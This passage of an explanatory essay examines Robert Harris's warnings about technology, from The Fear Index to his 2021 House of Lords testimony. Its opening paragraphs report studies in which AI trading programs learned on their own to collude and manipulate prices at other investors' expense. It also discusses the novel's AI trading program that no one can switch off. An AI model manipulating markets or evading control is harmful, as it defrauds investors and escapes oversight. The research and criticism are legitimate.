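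Newer experiments come closer to VIXAL-4. The programs in the collusion study only react to what has already happened. The same economists have now tested programs that plan by estimating how an order today will change the market they face tomorrow. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), when many investors buy simply because prices are rising, the planning programs learn to push the price up together, draw those investors in, and then sell together. They can also do this in reverse, starting with a fall. VIXAL-4 also makes its money from people whose reactions it can predict.

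People gave the simulated programs the goal of making a profit, and the programs found manipulation as a way to do it without being told to. The experiments therefore support Harris's claim that systems can slip out of control, but they do not support his claim about machines with their own aims.

The evidence is more reassuring on herding, in which many funds follow similar models and all sell at once. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of hedge funds that use AI move together less than those of other hedge funds. The AI funds' early lead in performance has also shrunk, so real firms have nothing like Hoffmann's unbeatable program. However, funds whose returns differ in ordinary months could still all sell in a panic.

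### Seeing the danger in time

Harris predicts that nobody will see the danger "until it's too late". The Foresight researchers used the term "normalisation of deviance" for one way this could happen. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined it to describe the people at NASA who launched the space shuttle Challenger after growing used to a fault that had not yet killed anyone. Tonkin applies the term to trading programs, but it fits their owners and regulators better. On 1 September 2010 trading volumes passed the peak of 6 May, and no official investigation followed. Similar disruptions hit the gas market in February 2011 and the oil market in June.

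Regulators are paying more attention now. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank told Parliament in April that it was running scenarios and simulations focused on herding, and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. It was responding to a committee that had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. But knowing what to look for is harder, because regulators have traditionally acted against collusion only on evidence of communication or intent, and Goldstein points out that learning programs can collude without either.

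## What Harris has said since 2012

Harris returned to technology in September 2019 with *The Second Sleep*. In 2012 he had worried that people might become subservient to intelligent computers, but his concern was now how people would live if computers stopped working.

The novel opens in 1468, when a young priest, Christopher Fairfax, rides to a village on Exmoor to bury its vicar. The setting seems medieval until Fairfax finds one of the dead man's relics, a slim black object with a bitten apple on the back. Technical civilisation ended in 2025. The Church restarted the calendar at the year 666, blamed the disaster on God's anger and made it heresy to study the past. That calendar places the story about 800 years after the collapse, although Harris put it in the twenty-fourth century in an interview with the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, *Robert Harris: The Second Sleep* (2019).

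Nobody in the book knows exactly what went wrong. Harris told Marsh (2019), in *Robert Harris diary*, that he wanted the catastrophe to be far in the past, so that his characters would have to piece it together from ruins. So his interviews are a better guide than the novel to what he thought might cause a collapse.

### Why he thinks society is fragile

Two British scares set him thinking. The first was the fuel crisis of September 2000. He calls it the tanker drivers' strike, but the tankers stopped running because hauliers and farmers angry about fuel tax blockaded refineries and depots. Harris, who lives in the country, suddenly could not get around, while petrol stations had huge queues and shops ran short. It alarmed him that so few people could cause such disruption.

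The second scare came in 2008, when people feared that failing banks would leave the cash machines empty. Harris told RNZ that "we really just have imaginary wealth", meaning that most money is an entry in a bank's records and is useless to its owner if the bank can't pay out.

Neither scare began with a computer, but both are evidence that a modern country keeps very little in reserve. In *Nobody cares if you lie anymore* (2019), Harris gave the Irish Times another example, the Honda factory 20 miles from where he lives. He said Honda would need the third-largest building in the world to store nine days' worth of components, so the parts have to arrive just before the workers need them. Computers make such tight scheduling possible, and a fault in them could interrupt many kinds of supply at once. Harris had heard that cyberwarfare could cause a week-long general outage, and he thought this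 might "push us off a moving ship" that society could never swim back to.

He believed the damage might be permanent because people have lost practical skills, and he told RNZ that they had lost them within about thirty years. This is the weakest step in his argument, since most people in 1900 couldn't have built a steam engine or smelted iron either. Recovery depends on whether enough specialists survive and can reach one another, and a week without computers would leave most of a country's engineers alive and its textbooks intact.

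His historical evidence is also weaker than he made it sound. He said that the Maya, with 40 cities and several million people, seemed to have vanished within a couple of decades. Their civilisation did collapse, but the great cities of the southern lowlands emptied over more than a century, slowly enough for people to move. Cities farther north flourished afterwards, and millions of Maya live in Central America and Mexico today.

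Harris also complained about phones. He told RNZ that people and their institutions could not cope with so much information and instant communication, and that it was unsettling both. Speaking to TheJournal.ie (2019), he compared civilisation to a theatre audience watching Shakespeare, in which somebody shouts "fire" and these very civilised people claw over one another to reach the exit. The two complaints are related, because a shortage becomes much worse once everyone hears about it and rushes to the shops.

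Harris also sees benefits in technology. He told the Irish Times that the internet had let him work in the countryside for 26 years. He was able to write *An Officer and a Spy* (2013), his novel about the Dreyfus affair, between January and July of one year because the documents he needed were online, including a secret file that historians had once found almost impossible to see.

By September 2020 he had become gloomier about what other people did online. In *We have moved into the age of irrationality*, by Prodger (2020), he traced the modern world to three wartime sites: Peenemünde, where German engineers developed rockets; Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers built early computers; and Los Alamos, where American scientists made the atomic bomb. He said that technology makes a sudden leap when a state backs an idea with unlimited resources and puts all the experts in one place.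 He saw Silicon Valley as the heir to Bletchley, but thought that its inventions were driving people apart and spreading conspiracy theories when they ought to have brought people together and begun a new enlightenment.

### His evidence to the House of Lords

On 26 May 2021 Harris appeared by video before the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. Its chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, said the members feared that policymakers lacked imagination, and some earlier witnesses had suggested that they talk to fiction writers. The other panellists were the science fiction writers Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton. According to the committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Harris began by saying that he could think of nothing more likely to waste the committee's time than a panel of novelists.

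Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO, asked the three what kind of disaster kept them awake at night. Harris named two of his own books. He said *The Fear Index* was about "artificial intelligence and the financial community". In his view, the Flash Crash had done no long-term damage, but it was a warning of how alarmingly things could develop with so many transactions and "the system getting out of control". This is a fair account of the crash, and more careful than some of what he said in 2012. He did not suggest that a machine might have aims.

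He spent the rest of his answer on *The Second Sleep*. He said much of the economy had moved into a digital realm and left policymakers behind. He brought up the events of 2000 and 2008 again. During the financial crisis, he said, the government had called in an expert from the City to help with contingency planning, and the expert told him that the planners had spent their first two weeks discussing how to distribute food in an emergency. Harris asked the peers to imagine the pandemic without Zoom, and called a breakdown in communications "the nightmare that keeps me awake at night".

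Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on artificial intelligence, asked whether new technologies might create existential risks, adding that Harris had partly answered already with "The Fear Index and AI". Harris replied that he was no expert, and that "us human beings as a species" worried him most. He said people carried nearly all the world's knowledge in their pockets and used it for "superstition, hysteria, conspiracy theories". He compared Twitter to the Roman mob that killed Cinna the poet after mistaking him for a political enemy of the same name. No particular technology necessarily worried him, he said, except in the licence it gave to human instincts.

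Harris chose to talk about people, even though Clement-Jones, an expert questioner, had given him an open invitation to talk about dangerous machines. He was not withdrawing what he had said about AI a few minutes before, since Clement-Jones had asked for worries beyond those in the two novels.

He developed the point when Lord Rees, the astronomer, asked about disasters that spread around the world. Harris said that a man with a knife or a suspect package at Oxford Circus could now paralyse London as 300 or 400 German bombers once had. This is an exaggeration, but he may have been thinking of November 2017, when a crowd there fled in the mistaken belief that shots had been fired, and sixteen people were hurt. He thought people were as resilient as ever, but "wired for alarm" in a way that their parents and grandparents were not. Alex Hoffmann makes a similar argument about the internet and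 mood swings in his sales pitch in *The Fear Index*. Ten years after the novel, Harris was making the argument to Parliament as his own view, though about society in general rather than share prices.

### Cyberattack as the most plausible disaster

Near the end of the session, Lord Mair asked each novelist to name the worst event in his books and say how likely it was. Harris chose the collapse in *The Second Sleep*. Nuclear weapons had frightened him most when he was young. He had also written a book about chemical and biological warfare, but no longer thought those weapons especially dangerous. He could imagine a cyberattack "pulling the pin on our society" and called it the most plausible disaster, though he acknowledged that Britain's defences might hold.

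This ranking did not include AI. Earlier, when Lord Willetts asked Harris whether he wanted people to act on his warnings, Harris had described both *The Fear Index* and *The Second Sleep* as novels about "cybertechnology". That is an odd label for *The Fear Index*, where the danger comes from a program that works too well, whereas people in *The Second Sleep* suffer because their machines have failed. The precautions differ too, since spare food, cash and paper records would help in a cyberattack but would not restrain a trading program that nobody could switch off.

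Much of his evidence about cyberattack came from private conversations. In 2019 he told RNZ that a very senior person in British intelligence had called it their number one problem, with Russia and China trading attacks with the West. He told the Lords about someone who had run British intelligence, possibly the same person, and about a minister who said that the average household used to have five days' supply of food and now had two. In the novel, and in the Irish Times interview where he credited the figures to a minister, the drop is from six days to two. Harris also told the Lords that his conversation with the minister took place "just before the pandemic", but the novel, which includes the remark, was published in September 2019. These slips are small and the threat is well documented, but his numbers aren't reliable enough to use for planning.

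His best public example came from only weeks earlier, in May 2021, when criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the east coast of the United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers who feared a shortage helped to create one by filling their tanks. This was the combination Harris described, a small cause followed by a panic, but the fuel was flowing again in less than a week.

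Hamilton thought such recoveries were normal. He mentioned the container ship that had jammed in the Suez Canal that spring and upset world trade. He said civilisation was now a web covering the whole world, and he expected it to buckle and twist without breaking. Tchaikovsky drew the opposite lesson from the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean. They depended on one another for trade, so when troubles hit them all at once, none could help the others.

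Later failures have so far supported Hamilton's view. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries, and in April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost electricity for most of a day. Both were accidents, and ordinary life resumed quickly after each. But Harris was thinking of an attack that kept everything down for a week, and surviving one-day failures does not prove that a country would survive that.

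### Tchaikovsky's robots

Tchaikovsky told the committee that Harris had "hit the nail on the head" about human nature, and then extended the idea to robots. He was uneasy about police forces using robots made by the American company Boston Dynamics, because a robot puts distance between a person and an act, so people can do terrible things and then claim that the machine must have gone wrong. He was not afraid that the robots would take over the world.

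Harris and Tchaikovsky both blame people, but Harris thinks technology gives foolish and malicious people more reach, while Tchaikovsky thinks it gives them an excuse. Tchaikovsky's view fits *The Fear Index* better than anything Harris said that morning. Hugo Quarry lets VIXAL-4 go on trading because it is making a fortune, and he can blame the computer if anyone asks him about the crash.

It also gives legislators something to do. Parliament can decide who is responsible for what a machine does, and require that person to keep records and be able to stop the machine, but it can't abolish hysteria. Public pressure can also work. Hamilton recalled that New Yorkers were horrified when the police sent one of these robots into their community, and that, as far as he knew, the police had withdrawn it.

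### "Scaring people"

Harris said that one of the joys of being a writer was that he could dream up problems without having to solve them. He saw his role as "scaring people and stimulating their imaginations". He told Willetts that the world was losing touch with how its own machines work. His father could take a car engine apart and put it back together, but Harris thought nobody could do that now, with so much computer technology in a car. He did not know what legislation could do about it, because the cause was simply what people were able to invent and what the market drove them to make.

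He also warned the peers against trusting fiction as a forecast. When he was growing up in the 1960s, writers promised that people would live on other planets and catch rockets like buses, but they completely missed the personal computer. Harris admired H. G. Wells for predicting aerial warfare and the tank, but he valued Orwell for understanding how a society could misuse technology. He said *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was not necessarily accurate, but its characters kept that idea alive for generations, when a work of management theory would have been forgotten. By that standard, *The Fear Index* can be worthwhile even if VIXAL-4 never becomes real.

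Fiction may also give people ideas. Harris said if he had thought of the 11 September 2001 attacks beforehand, he would have been reluctant to put them in a novel, because people might have accused him of inventing them. He suspected most novelists censored themselves this way. He also pointed out that the attackers needed only box cutters and fanaticism, which supported his view that the threat comes from within.

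Lord Triesman asked the last question, about what might cause civil order to break down. Harris answered with what he called a quantity theory of humanity, in which about 40% of people are pretty decent, 30% are not quite so decent, 5% are brilliant and shape society, and 10% are psychopaths. He cheerfully admitted that the percentages would not add up (they come to 85). The 10% is also much too high for clinical psychopathy, which psychologists usually put nearer 1%. But his point did not depend on the numbers. "In history, things go wrong when the psychopaths get into power," he said, giving Nazi Germany as his main example. He thought the essence of policy was to keep them from controlling the state.

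He believed that technology was making this harder. Five or six years earlier, an intelligent young man had insisted to him that the FBI and the CIA were behind the 2001 attacks. When Harris objected, the man replied angrily that he, at least, was willing to admit that Harris might be right. Harris thought that before the internet such theories had less to sustain them, and their believers did not have the same access to public debate as a prime minister. He concluded that people do not change, but that they now have the means to do themselves much greater harm.

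So Harris did have a policy, though a very old one, since elections, courts and a free press exist partly to keep dangerous people out of power and to remove them if they get in. His final answer implies that a powerful machine is most dangerous when the wrong person controls it, whereas in 2012 he feared that nobody would control it.

### Since ChatGPT

Sky broadcast its version of *The Fear Index*, with Josh Hartnett as Hoffmann, in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Harris is not known to have commented on AI for the series, and anything the actors said about it during promotion was their own opinion.

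Harris also says nothing about chatbots, the risks of AI or the use of books to train it in the main interviews and reports since then. These are Air Mail's *The Bard of Berkshire*, a long profile from June 2023; New Statesman's *Great politicians are like novelists* (2024); WSKG's *Robert Harris discusses his novel, 'Agrippa'* (2026), the transcript of an NPR interview; and *Robert Harris In Conversation*, Salter's (2026) account of a talk in York that September. He may have discussed AI in a podcast or at a festival, and his silence in these four pieces doesn't show what he thinks. He was promoting novels about a prime minister in 1914 and a Roman general, and his interviewers mostly asked about those.

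Harris raised his worries of 2021 again in other forms. He told the New Statesman that people now tailor their news to suit their prejudices, and that the period before the First World War felt uncomfortably like the present. In August 2026 he told NPR that the fall of the Roman Republic was a "standing warning to us today that democracy can be fragile". The future emperor Augustus had kept the elections, the senate and the debates as a façade while he held all the power.

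On AI and copyright, Robert Harris is easy to confuse with Joanne Harris, the novelist who wrote *Chocolat*. In 2025 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, published an open letter, *Protect authors’ livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work*, after The Atlantic reported that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on a pirated library of more than 7.5 million books. The society asked the government to summon Meta's executives before Parliament. The 23 people named at the foot of the letter include Joanne Harris and a Charles Harris, but not Robert Harris. He may have been among the more than 50,000 others who signed it online, or have signed one of several other letters from authors about AI training. He has rarely signed protest letters of any kind, though he signed one about the Iraq War after the journalist Paul Foot rang and urged him to.
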